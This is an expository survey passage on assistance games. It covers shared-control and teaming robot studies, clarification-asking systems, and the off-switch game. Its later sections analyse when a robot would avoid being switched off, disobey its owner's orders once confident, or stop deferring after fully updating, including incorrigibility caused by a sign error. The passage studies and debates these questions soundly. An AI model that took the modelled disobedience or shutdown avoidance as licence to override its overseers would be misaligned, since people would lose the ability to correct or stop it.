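They give efficient algorithms for both players that reach α = 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. Total regret grows no faster than T<sup>3/4</sup>, apart from logarithmic factors, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. If the two agree beforehand on a code she can use to signal a change of plan, regret grows only as T<sup>1/2</sup>. Halving the average shortfall then takes about 4 times as many rounds, compared with 16 times without the code.

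Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can improve on the 63% figure in every game, unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Suppose the person has three gestures and the robot has dozens of possible responses, each of which would suit some of her wishes. The robot can use at most three responses, one for each gesture, so the problem is to find the three that together suit the most wishes. This is the *maximum coverage problem*, and computer scientists already knew that reliably getting more than 63% of the best answer is intractable.

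Coverage also shows where the figure 1 − 1/e comes from. Suppose the best three responses together suit 100 wishes. Whatever we have picked so far, at least one of those three would close at least a third of the gap between our total and 100. If we always add the response that suits the most additional wishes, the gap is at most 67 after one pick, 44 after two and 30 after three, so we are sure to suit at least 70 wishes. As the number of gestures grows, the guaranteed share falls towards 1 − 1/e. The algorithm that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use is more elaborate, but it also relies on diminishing returns.

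These results are about worst cases, and the pair may do much better in an ordinary kitchen. The guarantee requires the human to run her half of the algorithm, which means changing her plan only rarely while the assistant adapts to her. Her preferences also mustn't depend on how earlier rounds went. If an adversary could choose them in response to play, the pair could keep losing a constant amount per round forever in some games. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues list long interactions under one fixed preference, the setting of the original game, as a problem for future work.

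### A robot that can't be turned

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, look for assistance games whose optimal solution is easy to compute. They begin with a case in which a robot that interprets people literally leaves those people no control over the result.

A person and a robot are building a shape out of four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The person will add the third and the robot will add the fourth. If she wants the tall shape, one of these two blocks should go on top and the other at the side, in either order. If she wants the wide shape, both should go at the side.

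The robot thinks she probably wants the tall shape and gives the wide one a probability of b. It assumes that she picks sensible moves without considering what the robot will make of them. Someone who wants the wide shape must go to the side, while someone who wants the tall one could equally well do either. So if she goes to the side, the robot's belief in the wide shape becomes

$$\frac{b}{b + \tfrac12(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

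At b = 30%, this is how her options turn out.

| Her move | Belief in the wide shape | Robot's move | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side | 46% | Top | Tall |
| Top | 0% | Side | Tall |

She gets the tall shape whatever she does. The formula reaches 50% only when b is at least a third, so a robot that starts out more than two-thirds sure of the tall shape will always build it. Assuming she is more rational doesn't help, because the formula already assumes she never makes a mistake. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this an *inference ceiling*. The robot updates its belief correctly by Bayes' rule, but for that one move her actions affect its choice no more than they would affect a fixed-reward robot's.

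Their remedy is a robot that expects her to anticipate this. It models the human as knowing that she is dealing with a literal robot that sometimes picks the worse move. If the literal robot's β is 1, and each block scores +1 in the right place and −1 in the wrong place, her two moves have these average values.

| What she wants | Value of going to the side | Value of going on top |
|---|---|---|
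| Wide | 0.92 | −0.24 |
| Tall | 1.08 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants the tall shape now has a reason to go on top, because that move is clear to the literal robot, which is then less likely to spoil the shape. A side move is therefore evidence that she wants the wide shape. A robot that reasons this way raises its belief in the wide shape from 30% to 93% after a side move if it assumes her β is 5, and it approaches certainty as β grows. It then puts its own block at the side and completes the wide shape. If the imagined literal robot never slipped, both of her moves would be equally good for the tall shape and equally bad for the wide one, so her choice would not show which shape she wanted.

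One round of this reasoning gives an optimal solution to the whole game under two conditions. Each goal must have best moves that it shares with no other goal, and the person must lose no reward by making those moves, even if the robot already knew her goal. The blocks meet both conditions. Paperclips and staples don't, because a person with θ = 0.49 has to give up 0.02 to send her signal, and three possible actions can't separate infinitely many values of θ. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac give an algorithm that checks the conditions and then returns the solution. Its running time is proportional to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions, so it is fast enough for a robot to run while it works.

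They confirmed the results by calculation, with no human participants, across a range of starting beliefs. The literal robot stayed below its ceiling for all of them, and the other robot exceeded it. They leave for later the games in which one move is best for several goals, which probably include most household tasks. They also argue that their robot gives people more control even if its model of them is wrong, because it responds more strongly to people's actions. That is true for someone who has learned how the robot responds, but someone who wants the tall shape and absent-mindedly puts her block at the side will get the wide one.

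## What happened when robots learned the goal while working with people

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested their block-building robot only by calculation. Other researchers have had people work with robots that infer a goal, and compared these with robots that commit to a single goal or ignore the person. People mostly finished sooner, or did less of the work, when the robot started helping before it was sure of the goal, although in one experiment a robot that ignored them was the fastest.

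### Helping before the target is clear

In *shared control*, a person steers a robot arm with a joystick while the robot adds its own movements. Many of these robots first predict which object the person wants, and help only once they are confident. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) describes a robot that helps from the start.

The robot holds a belief over the objects on the table. It updates this belief from the person's joystick movements, on the assumption that she is noisily rational. For each object g, it calculates Q<sub>g</sub>, the cost of finishing the job if g is what she wants, and then averages over its belief:

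$$Q(b, a, u) = \sum_g b(g)\,Q_g(x, a, u)$$

Here x is the arm's position, u is her joystick input, a is a possible robot movement, and b(g) is the probability that she wants g. The robot favours movements with a low average cost.

Suppose a cup stands ahead and to the left of the robot's gripper, and a canteen ahead and to the right. Moving forward brings the gripper closer to both, so the robot moves forward before it is clear which one the user wants. Moving a centimetre to the left gains one unit of reward if she wants the cup and loses one if she wants the canteen. If both are equally likely, the expected gain is zero, and the robot leaves the sideways steering to her. If the probability that she wants the cup rises to 70%, moving left gains 0.4 units on average, so the robot begins to help with that too.

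This calculation assumes that the robot will learn her goal at the next instant, whatever it does now. The robot therefore never moves just to find out what she wants, and it never asks. Javdani and colleagues accept this because she is steering all the time, which keeps giving the robot information about her goal. They also have the robot count only her joystick movements as evidence. If it treated its own movement towards the cup as a sign that she wanted the cup, every such movement would make it more confident in the same guess.

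Ten people, all experienced in robotics, tested the robot by steering its arm to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. The comparison robot used the same predictions but picked the most likely object as the goal, and it helped only when the gripper was near a target. People finished significantly faster and used the joystick less with the robot that stayed uncertain about the goal. But they felt less in control with it and tended to prefer the comparison robot, although that preference was not statistically significant. One participant got faster with practice but still disliked the feeling that the robot had "a mind of its own".

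*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) reports a clearer result on a harder task. In the study, 23 able-bodied people used a commercial assistive arm to line up a fork above one of three bites of food. The arm's joystick controls only two directions at a time, so steering it means switching repeatedly between three modes. Each person tried four methods: steering unaided, a robot that waited until it was confident of one bite, a robot that held a belief about which bite the person wanted, and a fully automatic robot that chose the bite itself.

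For 69% of the time, the robot that waited was not confident enough to help, and it took 29.4 seconds on average to start. People finished the whole job in 18.5 seconds on average with the robot that held a belief. They also speared the right bite more often than with the robot that waited or with no help, and eight of the 22 people in the analysis never had to switch modes. This time people ranked the robot that held a belief above the one that waited, even though they again felt less in control.

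Javdani and colleagues think the order of the work explains much of the difference between the two tasks. Turning the fork to point downwards was the tedious part, and people had to do it before anyone could tell which bite they wanted. In the grasping task, the hand needed little rotation, and a robot that waited could still do it at the end. So a robot loses little by waiting until it is confident about the goal if the hard part of the job comes after that.

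The fully automatic robot was the fastest of the four, but it had no information about what anyone wanted to eat. One person complained that "it did not account for the marshmallow I wanted". On average, people ranked steering the robot without help above both full automation and the robot that waited, but the differences were not significant.

The robot that held a belief about which bite the person wanted also had a fault. When its camera slightly misjudged a bite's position, it kept pulling the fork back to the wrong spot while the person tried to correct it. This happened because the robot treated the bites' positions as certain, even though it was uncertain about which one she wanted.

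### When a fixed order was faster

In shared control, the person and the robot move the same arm. Javdani and colleagues also tested a task in which each did a separate job. A two-armed robot called HERB stamped four gift boxes while a person tied a ribbon around each. They couldn't easily work on the same box at once, so HERB had reason to predict which box the person would choose next.

Twenty-eight people tried three versions of HERB, and the analysis covers 26 of those people. One version stamped the boxes in a fixed, random order. Another waited until it was 50% sure of the person's next box, then committed to a different box. The third kept updating its belief and changed course whenever the person did. Javdani and colleagues counted a collision when HERB's hand came within 8 centimetres of the person's.

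| Version of HERB | HERB's own time | Total time | Trials with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | 46.4 seconds | 58.6 seconds | 12 of 26 |
| Predict, then commit | 56.7 seconds | 60.6 seconds | 8 of 26 |
| Keep updating | 64.6 seconds | 65.9 seconds | 0 of 26 |

The version that kept updating took significantly longer to finish the whole job than either of the other two. People spent less time waiting for it than for the fixed version, but only by about a second (0.46 seconds against 1.62). Their ratings depended on whether there had been a collision, and beyond that did not differ significantly between versions.

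Some of the delay may have come from slower software rather than uncertainty. The two faster versions used an optimised motion planner, while the updating version had to replan continuously with simpler methods, so it's unclear from the experiment how much of the delay each caused. Even so, if the boxes had been out of the person's reach, there would have been no collisions to avoid and the fixed order would have been the better choice.

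### What a push tells the robot

A joystick is designed for directing a robot, but people also push the arm itself. Robots usually handle these pushes with *impedance control*, in which the arm behaves as if a spring and a damper held it to its planned path. The first of the two clips from Dragan's laboratory shows an arm behaving this way.

Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, instead treat the push as evidence about the reward. The paper extends work that Bajcsy and colleagues first published in 2017. The reward for a path ξ is θ·Φ(ξ). Φ(ξ) is the total of each feature along the path, such as closeness to the table, and θ gives each feature's weight, which only the person knows.

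When she pushes, the robot bends its planned path ξ<sub>r</sub> smoothly in the direction of the push. The result, ξ<sub>h</sub>, stands for the path she would have liked. The robot assumes that she is noisily rational, so she probably prefers the bent path to the planned one. After some approximations, its best new estimate of θ is the one that maximises

$$\theta \cdot \left(\Phi(\xi_h) - \Phi(\xi_r)\right) - \frac{1}{2\alpha}\lVert \theta - \hat\theta \rVert^2$$

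The first term favours weights that make the bent path score better than the planned one. The second keeps the new weights close to the old estimate θ̂, and a larger α lets one push change them more. Setting the derivative to zero gives the update rule:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{new}} = \hat\theta + \alpha\left(\Phi(\xi_h) - \Phi(\xi_r)\right)$$

The robot raises the weight of any feature the push increased and lowers the weight of any feature the push reduced. It then plans the rest of the trip with the new weights.

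Suppose she pushes the arm down because it is carrying her mug too high, and accidentally tips the mug a little. The total for closeness to the table rises from 2 to 5, and the total for keeping the mug upright falls from 9 to 8. With α at 0.1, the weight on closeness rises by 0.3, as she wanted, but the weight on keeping the mug upright falls by 0.1. She has to push again to correct the unintended change. Losey and colleagues therefore built a second version, which updates only the weight of the feature that changed most. In this example, it would raise the weight on closeness by 0.3 and leave the other weight unchanged.

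Both versions keep a single best estimate of the weights rather than a full probability distribution over them, because the exact calculation is too slow for an arm that has to react while someone is pushing it. In simulation, this shortcut did almost as well as a more complete solution computed offline. But a single estimate includes no measure of uncertainty, so the robot has no basis for deciding when to ask the person what they want.

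Ten people from the Berkeley community, all with technical backgrounds, compared the learning arm with an ordinary springy one. The arm carried a cup in three tasks and began each one with a mistake, either letting the cup tilt, carrying it too high or passing it over a laptop. Losey and colleagues chose the correct behaviour and showed it to the participants beforehand. With the learning arm, people pushed less hard and for less time, and the arm's path was closer to the correct one. On a seven-point scale, they rated its understanding of what they wanted at 5.1, against 1.7 for the springy arm. They did not find it more predictable, and one said that after a hard enough push it would sometimes "seem to fall into another mode".

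The springy arm was a weak baseline because it returned to the wrong path however often people corrected it. The learning arm also had only one unknown weight to learn in each task, and its designers had already given it the right feature. The experiment is good evidence that a robot should learn from a push when it already has the features the push might be correcting. It doesn't compare an arm that keeps a full belief over possible weights with one that keeps a single estimate.

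A second study, with twelve people, compared the two versions of the update rule. When both the height and the angle of the cup were wrong, the version that updated one feature at a time reached more accurate final weights. When only the height was wrong, that version protected the angle, which had been right from the start, but learned the height less well. In both tasks it changed weights in the wrong direction less often, and participants noticed that they had fewer mistakes to undo. But how long and how hard they pushed did not differ significantly between the two versions.

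### Building a house without seeing the plan

The robots described so far chose among a few objects or adjusted a few weights. *AssistanceZero* applies the assistance game to a much larger problem, in which a person builds a house in the video game Minecraft with help from a program that can't see the plan. The site is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, and each cell can hold one of ten types of block, counting air. There are more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible houses, while earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. The pair gains 1 point for each action that brings the site closer to the plan and loses 1 for each action that takes it further away.

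The researchers first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that learns by trial and error. An assistant trained this way could build a house when it knew the plan, but without the plan it learned to do almost nothing, because most blocks it placed early in training were wrong and lost points. The best version built about 7% of the house. To achieve that, the researchers had to reward the assistant only for its own actions, which they warn could be dangerous because the assistant might stop the person from placing blocks in order to place them itself.

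Their own algorithm, also called AssistanceZero, separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It adapts AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo. A neural network looks at everything that has happened so far and produces four outputs:

- the probability of each type of block in every cell of the finished house
- what the person is likely to do next
- which actions look promising for the assistant
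- how many points the pair can expect from here on

The assistant then simulates many possible continuations. In each one, it picks its own action, samples the person's action from the network's predictions, and estimates the points by averaging over the houses she might want. If the predictions give a 70% chance that a cell should hold wood, placing wood there is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average. At 40%, it is worth −0.2, and the assistant does better to wait or work elsewhere. The network updates its predictions after every simulated move by the person, so the plan can allow for what the assistant may soon learn.

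With a simulated person, this assistant built 27% of the house and cut the person's actions from 200 to 158. It needed to search through imagined continuations only during training. The trained network did just as well when it chose actions directly, so much of the heavy computation happens before anyone uses the assistant.

Training also required a model of how people build, and the usual assumption that people are noisily rational worked badly. A simulated builder close to noisily rational finished 79% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%. Assistants trained with builders of this kind were among the worst. A model that combined planning with imitation of 18 recorded building sessions by five people worked better. It finished 26% of the house in three minutes and predicted people's actions much more accurately.

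They then compared their assistant, AssistanceZero, with two programs that learned by imitation, as many language-model assistants do. One predicted what the builder would do next and acted when it was confident. The other had further training on recordings of an expert human assistant. In simulation, the builder needed 245 actions when working alone, about 240 with either imitator, and 179 with AssistanceZero.

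In the final study, sixteen people each built the same house five times. The first time was for practice. They then built it alone, with the expert-trained imitator, with AssistanceZero, and with an expert human assistant, in an order that varied between people. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They particularly liked how it responded to correction. If it built the walls too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

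These participants had a blueprint of the house on their screens, so they knew exactly what they wanted, which people at home often don't. A wrong block in Minecraft is also easy to remove. Neither imitator inferred a plan and committed to its best guess, so the study can't separate the benefit of holding a belief over many plans from the benefit of a better training method.

### Robots that follow instructions in words

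Many newer robots run on *vision-language-action models*, neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. Developers usually train these models to imitate demonstrations. The models often have no explicit reward and no explicit belief about what the person wants, so it is hard to tell whether they are uncertain about their goal.

Some of these models barely use the instruction. *LangForce* (2026) compares a standard model with one that sees only the images, using simulated tasks for a robot arm. In three of the four groups of tasks, each scene has only one task, and the model without instructions succeeded 86% to 99.6% of the time, close to the standard model. In the fourth group, the same scene is used for several tasks, and the model without instructions succeeded only 9.8% of the time, compared with 97.4% for the standard model.

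*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports a similar pattern when a model that normally receives instructions gets a blank one. The model π<sub>0.5</sub> acted on a guess from the scene, completing 31.6% of tasks in which the scene gave strong clues and 5.8% of those in which it didn't. A simple classifier could use the internal activity of each language-capable model in the study to identify the kind of prompt it had received more than 99% of the time, but this information had little effect on behaviour.

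### Deciding when to ask

One way around this is to let a language model plan, and to measure its uncertainty from outside. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one. Its system, KnowNo, has the language model write four possible next steps and adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability.

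These probabilities may be badly wrong, so KnowNo corrects for the errors with a statistical method called *conformal prediction*. The designers collect example scenes, label the right step in each, and record the probability that the model gave it. Suppose there are nine scenes, and the model gave the right step 95%, 90%, 90%, 85%, 80%, 70%, 60%, 40% and 10%. If a new scene resembles these, the probability of its right step is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth among the ten. It therefore has an 80% chance of ranking in the top eight, which means being at least 40%. To succeed 80% of the time, the robot should keep every option with a probability of at least 40%. If only one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks the person.

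Suppose the model gives the plastic bowl 75% and the metal bowl 20%. Only the plastic bowl passes the 40% threshold, so the robot puts it in the microwave without asking. If the designers want 90% success, the threshold drops to 10%. Both bowls now pass, and the robot asks. In general, for a success rate of 1 − ε, the shortlist C(x) for a scene x must contain the right step y often enough that

$$P\left(y \in C(x)\right) \ge 1 - \epsilon$$

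Ren and colleagues used 400 example scenes and a slightly stricter threshold to allow for chance variation in which scenes they had collected. For tasks with several steps, they calibrated on whole sequences, using the lowest probability the model assigned to any correct step. They report that KnowNo reached the chosen success rates in simulation and on real robots with 10% to 24% less human help than the methods they compared it with.

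The guarantee holds no matter how poor the model's probabilities are, but poor probabilities make the shortlists longer and the robot ask questions more often. The guarantee requires that new scenes resemble the example scenes and that people answer correctly. It applies to the average over all scenes, so a robot could meet its target and still fail at one kind of request nearly every time.

KnowNo also doesn't account for how bad a mistake would be. It uses the same threshold for both decisions, even though a metal bowl in the microwave could start a fire and the wrong cup might not matter. The office robot in the desk example would ask about the bowl and guess about the cup, because it weighs the value of an answer against the burden of asking. To make KnowNo more careful about fires, designers would have to raise the success rate for every decision and accept more questions about cups.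 A follow-up, *LBAP* (2024), changes how the robot judges its options by adding a measure of whether each one is feasible.

### Whether current models notice that a request is unclear

KnowNo uses a rule outside the language model to make the robot ask questions. Without such a rule, recent models often don't ask. *CLARA* (2026) reports that large vision-language models tend to overestimate how well they have understood a vague command, and that the results in many cases differ drastically from what the person wanted. A system that first asked targeted questions gave more consistent results, and a user study found them closer to what people intended. The tests did not involve robots working in the real world, which *CLARA* leaves to future work.

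*ProGAL-VLA* (2026) uses a test closer to robotics. A scene might contain two red blocks, a blue block and a red apple. If the instruction is to pick up the blue block, the model should do so. If the instruction is to pick up "the block", the model should output a marker requesting clarification instead of choosing one. This second part measures whether the model detects the ambiguity, but not whether it can ask a useful question or act sensibly on the answer.

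A good test must also penalise unnecessary questions, or a model could pass by asking every time. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Ask* (2025) does this for questions about images. It mixes clear questions with ambiguous ones, then measures how many of the ambiguous ones lead the model to ask for clarification and how many of its requests were justified. People also judge whether each request is relevant to the image and reflects something the user might plausibly have meant. The same scoring would suit a robot, although a robot's questions also interrupt someone who is busy with their own part of the job.

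Developers are also trying to train models to ask for clarification. The survey *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes AskToAct, which learns to request missing details by training on deliberately incomplete instructions and a large collection of clarification dialogues. Other systems in the survey try to infer the intended target by reasoning about the scene.

In *Affordance-Aware Interactive Decision-Making and Execution for Ambiguous Instructions*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2026) have the robot explore instead. When told "I'm thirsty", it looks around for cups and drinks. If it finds that water is the only drink in the kitchen, it doesn't need to ask the person what she wants. If there is also cola, it still has to find out which one she wants.

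## Letting people correct or stop the robot

A robot shows *deference* when it leaves a decision to its owner, such as by asking whether she wants water or cola. Deference includes letting her decide whether to stop the robot altogether. Russell and his collaborators claim that being uncertain about its objective gives a robot a reason to accept correction, and that a robot with a fixed reward has no such reason.

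If a robot earns 10 points for delivering coffee and someone switches it off halfway across the room, it never earns the points. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues quote Russell's line that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". If the robot's planner can predict that being switched off would lose the points, it will prefer plans in which nobody stops the robot, even if the robot has no survival instinct. The planner in an ordinary robot arm usually doesn't predict this, so the argument matters more as robots get better at planning.

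### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduce the problem to a single decision in what they call the *off-switch game*. The robot, which moves first, is considering one action. That action is worth U to the person, and only she knows U.

| Robot's move | What happens next | Worth to her |
|---|---|---|
| Act | The robot goes ahead without giving her a say | U |
| Wait | She hears the plan, then allows it or switches the robot off | U or 0 |
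| Switch itself off | Nothing | 0 |

The robot aims to get her as much reward as possible, so the last column is also the robot's payoff. At the desk covered in papers, U is 10 with 70% probability and −20 with 30% probability. An owner who never makes mistakes will allow the filing if it is worth 10 and stop it if it is worth −20. Waiting is therefore worth 7 on average, acting is worth 1, and switching off is worth 0, so the robot waits.

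Write Δ for the robot's incentive to wait, which is the value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative. If the person always chooses correctly,

$$\Delta = \min\left\{\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\;\; \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\right\} \ge 0$$

The first term is how much the robot gains by waiting rather than switching off, and the second is how much it gains by waiting rather than acting. At the desk they are 7 and 6, so Δ is 6. This equals the value of information in the original desk example, because whether she presses the switch gives the robot the same information. Δ is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for her, however confident it is. Even if the robot is 99% confident that she wants the papers filed, it gains 0.2 by waiting.

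A fixed-reward robot gains nothing by waiting, just as it gained nothing by asking, and it expects to lose something if she might press the switch by mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, however, that a person may know things about the world that the robot doesn't. If the stated reward includes a penalty for collisions, a shout of "stop" could be good evidence that someone is standing behind the robot. But the robot has no reason to stop merely because she doesn't want the job done.

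A robot that is uncertain about what a person wants has a reason to wait and let her switch it off only if it also expects her to press the switch more often when its action would be bad for her. If it treats the switch as a random event, like a power cut, waiting gives it some chance of acting and some chance of being off. That can't be better than immediately choosing whichever of the two it expects to be better.

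### An owner who makes mistakes

Real people sometimes stop a robot that is doing what they want, or let it carry on when they shouldn't. Suppose the owner makes the wrong choice with probability e, whichever way she should have chosen. Waiting is now worth

$$0.7 \times 10(1-e) - 0.3 \times 20e = 7 - 13e$$

Acting is still worth 1, so the robot waits if e is below 6/13, or about 46%. This means the owner must be right more than about 54% of the time, the same accuracy the robot needed when asking her a question. If the robot is 95% confident that she wants the papers filed, she must be much more reliable for it to wait.

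| Robot's confidence | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Waits if she errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 − 13e | 46% of the time |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 − 10.5e | 9.5% of the time |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 2.0% of the time |

We can get the same thresholds by asking what the robot would conclude if she told it to stop. Suppose it is 95% confident that she wants the papers filed, and she errs 10% of the time. By Bayes' rule, her "stop" lowers its confidence to 68%. Filing is still worth about 0.36 on average, so the robot would file the papers instead of leaving the decision to her.

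In some cases we want a robot to ignore its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. There is good reason to think the car should drive there safely, and little reason to trust the toddler with an off switch.

In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) allow the two kinds of mistake to have different probabilities. When the robot is 70% confident that the owner wants the papers filed, waiting is worth 7(1 − f) − 6g, where f is the chance that she blocks filing she wants and g is the chance that she allows filing she doesn't want. If she never allows unwanted filing but blocks half of the filing she wants, waiting is worth 3.5, and the robot waits. If she nervously stops everything, waiting is worth 0, and the robot files the papers without waiting, because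 it learns nothing from her "stop". The same method works for any belief and any pattern of mistakes. It needs only the chance that the action is good, the average gain if it is, the average loss if it isn't, and her reliability in each case.

### How uncertainty and reliability trade off

People are more likely to make a mistake when the options are nearly equal. To allow for this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write π(U) for the probability that she lets the robot go ahead when the action is worth U. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then

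$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,P(C)$$

Here π′(U) is the slope of π. Its average measures her *responsiveness*, meaning how much more likely she is to allow an action if it is worth slightly more. C is a *correction*, in which she overrules what the robot would have done by itself. If μ is positive, she does this by pressing the switch. If μ is negative, the robot would have switched itself off, and she corrects it by letting it act.

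The formula comes from a property of the normal distribution:

$$\mathbb{E}[U\pi(U)] = \mu\,\mathbb{E}[\pi(U)] + \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]$$

The left-hand side is the value of waiting. If μ is positive, acting is worth μ, and subtracting μ from the value of waiting leaves the variance term minus μ times the probability that she presses the switch. The robot would expect to lose that last product if she pressed the switch at random. The variance term is the robot's gain from her choice depending on U.

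Suppose the robot expects an action to be worth 9. The person estimates the action's value with a normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 9, and allows the action if the estimate is above zero.

| Robot's standard deviation σ | Gain from her responsiveness | Loss if presses were random | Δ | Robot's move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3.20 | 2.47 | 0.73 | Wait |
| 6 | 0.94 | 1.82 | −0.88 | Act |

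The person's reliability and the action's expected value are the same in both rows. The first robot waits only because it is less sure of the action's actual value.

In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) study a robot that has to use data to form its belief about what a person wants. In a *signalling game*, one player knows something and sends a message, and the other player acts on that message. Here the message is a list of the person's choices, such as which of two amounts of butter makes the better risotto. The robot uses these choices to estimate how much she would like any amount of butter, and how uncertain each estimate is. It can then use a new recipe, keep to the usual one, or leave the choice to her.

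Benavoli and colleagues prove that if a person sometimes confuses options of similar value, a robot with no uncertainty about what she wants never does best by deferring to her. Uncertainty is therefore necessary for deferring to be the best choice, but it isn't sufficient, because an uncertain robot may still judge her too unreliable. If answering also takes the person's time, a robot with no uncertainty won't defer even to someone who never makes mistakes, because deferring would otherwise be only as good as deciding for itself, and the lost time makes it worse.

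Benavoli and colleagues then ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 noisy choices. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of her tastes never deferred. Robots using three different approximations of the full belief did defer, and their decisions differed little. An approximation that takes little computation may therefore be good enough. The researchers interpret every failure to defer as disabling the off switch, which is too strong for most household robots, because a robot that files papers without asking may still have a switch that works.

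### Too sure, or not sure enough

Excess uncertainty makes a robot less useful, as the earlier discussion of the off-switch game noted, so making every robot very uncertain has a drawback. The desk example can show how serious each mistake is. Suppose the owner errs 20% of the time and the designer sets the robot's confidence wrongly.

| True chance she wants filing | Robot's confidence | Robot's move | Her average reward | With the right confidence |
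|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 95% | Act | 1 | 4.4 |
| 95% | 70% | Wait | 7.4 | 8.5 |

The overconfident robot is hard to correct because it doesn't let its user block filing, even when she could have prevented a lot of bad filing. The underconfident robot does let her, but this does more harm than good because she mostly blocks filing she wants. In this example, overconfidence is three times as bad a mistake as underconfidence.

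The balance can change when the robot has more options. If there are ten ways to sort the papers and the robot has no idea which the customer prefers, it will propose the right one only one time in ten. She can reject the wrong proposals, but then her papers stay unsorted and the robot is of little help. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore advise designers to represent the robot's uncertainty accurately, but a designer who could do so exactly would already know a great deal about the customer.

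### What obedience costs

The off-switch game is about when a robot should leave a decision to a person. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines whether a robot should follow a person's orders. In the paper's model, the person gives an order at every step, and the robot decides whether to carry it out. The robot learns what she wants from all her orders so far.

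Suppose the office robot finds the same kind of papers every day and starts out 50% sure that the owner wants them filed. Her preference never changes, but she gives the wrong order 20% of the time. On Monday and Tuesday she says "file them", which raises the robot's confidence to 94%. On Wednesday she says "leave them", and its confidence falls back to 80%. Filing is still worth 4 on average, so the robot files the papers despite her order.

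Averaged over all the orders she might give, this robot earns her 3.44 on the third day, while one that always obeys earns her 2. It follows her third order 84% of the time. Milli and colleagues prove more generally that, if the robot's model is right, a robot that acts on its full belief does at least as well as one that always obeys, and the two behave the same only if the person never makes mistakes. As the robot learns more, it comes closer to following her orders only when they are best for her. A less reliable person gains more from this in the long run but waits longer for it, because her orders are weaker evidence of what she wants.

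In this model, a robot that always obeys gives up some benefit, and it gives up more as it learns. Anyone who wants a robot that stops whenever a person says so must accept that it will sometimes stop when it shouldn't. That may be worth accepting, since an unnecessary stop often wastes a few seconds and an unnecessary movement can break someone's wrist. In the desk example, the possible loss of 20 is also larger than the possible gain of 10, but the robot still disobeyed on Wednesday.

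Milli and colleagues themselves recommend erring on the side of obedience, because the proof assumes that the robot's model is right. They found that a robot whose model omits something the person cares about obeys less than it should, while a robot whose model includes irrelevant features obeys more. Designers who are unsure whether a feature matters should therefore include it.

They also studied a simpler robot that ignores its prior and uses whichever reward makes her orders most likely. With a limit on how extreme that reward can be, this robot follows her first order whenever some reward it considers possible would make that order best. A robot that uses its full belief might refuse if its prior weighs strongly against that order. The simpler robot should nearly always obey the first order, so if it doesn't, its model probably lacks a feature, and it should defer more.

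### When there is nothing left to learn

On this account, a robot accepts correction because it learns from being corrected. The AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that once the robot has learned all it can from people, it will no longer have this reason to defer and will act on its own conclusions, whatever people say. He calls this the *problem of fully updated deference*.

The thresholds for the desk already suggest this. As the robot's confidence rises from 70% to 99%, the error rate it will tolerate falls from 46% to 2%. Even a robot stuck at 90% will act on the average reward, like the robot whose owner was away, if it expects nothing she says or does to change its confidence.

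One answer is that such a robot no longer needs correcting. Suppose it is rightly 99% sure that she wants the papers filed, and she makes mistakes 5% of the time. Waiting for her scores 9.4 on average and acting scores 9.7, so she does slightly better if it ignores her. Hadfield-Menell told Filan something similar, provided that the designer had set up the inference correctly.

That condition is the weak point, because people want an off switch mainly for cases where the designer got something wrong. A robot can reach 99% confidence by learning from either a good model or a bad one, and in both cases it will treat her attempt to stop it as one of her occasional mistakes.

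A commenter on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) makes this objection more precise. An irrational person causes little trouble if the robot knows how she is irrational. A wrong human model or prior is more serious, because her behaviour can correct the robot's belief about the objective but not the assumptions the robot uses to interpret that behaviour. The commenter would like people to be able to correct the robot at every level, but doubts that current mathematics can express this. A reply from the post's side suggests making the robot uncertain about human models too. I think that would help, but the designer would still have to choose which human models to include, and the same problem could arise with that choice.

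### Mistakes in the robot's own program

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a small programming error can remove the incentive entirely. Suppose a programmer leaves out a minus sign, so that the robot values unwanted filing at +20 instead of −20. The robot is still uncertain about what the owner wants and still updates its belief by Bayes' rule. But filing now scores either 10 or 20, so nothing she says can make leaving the papers score better. The off-switch theorem doesn't apply to this robot, because the robot now assigns no probability to filing being bad.

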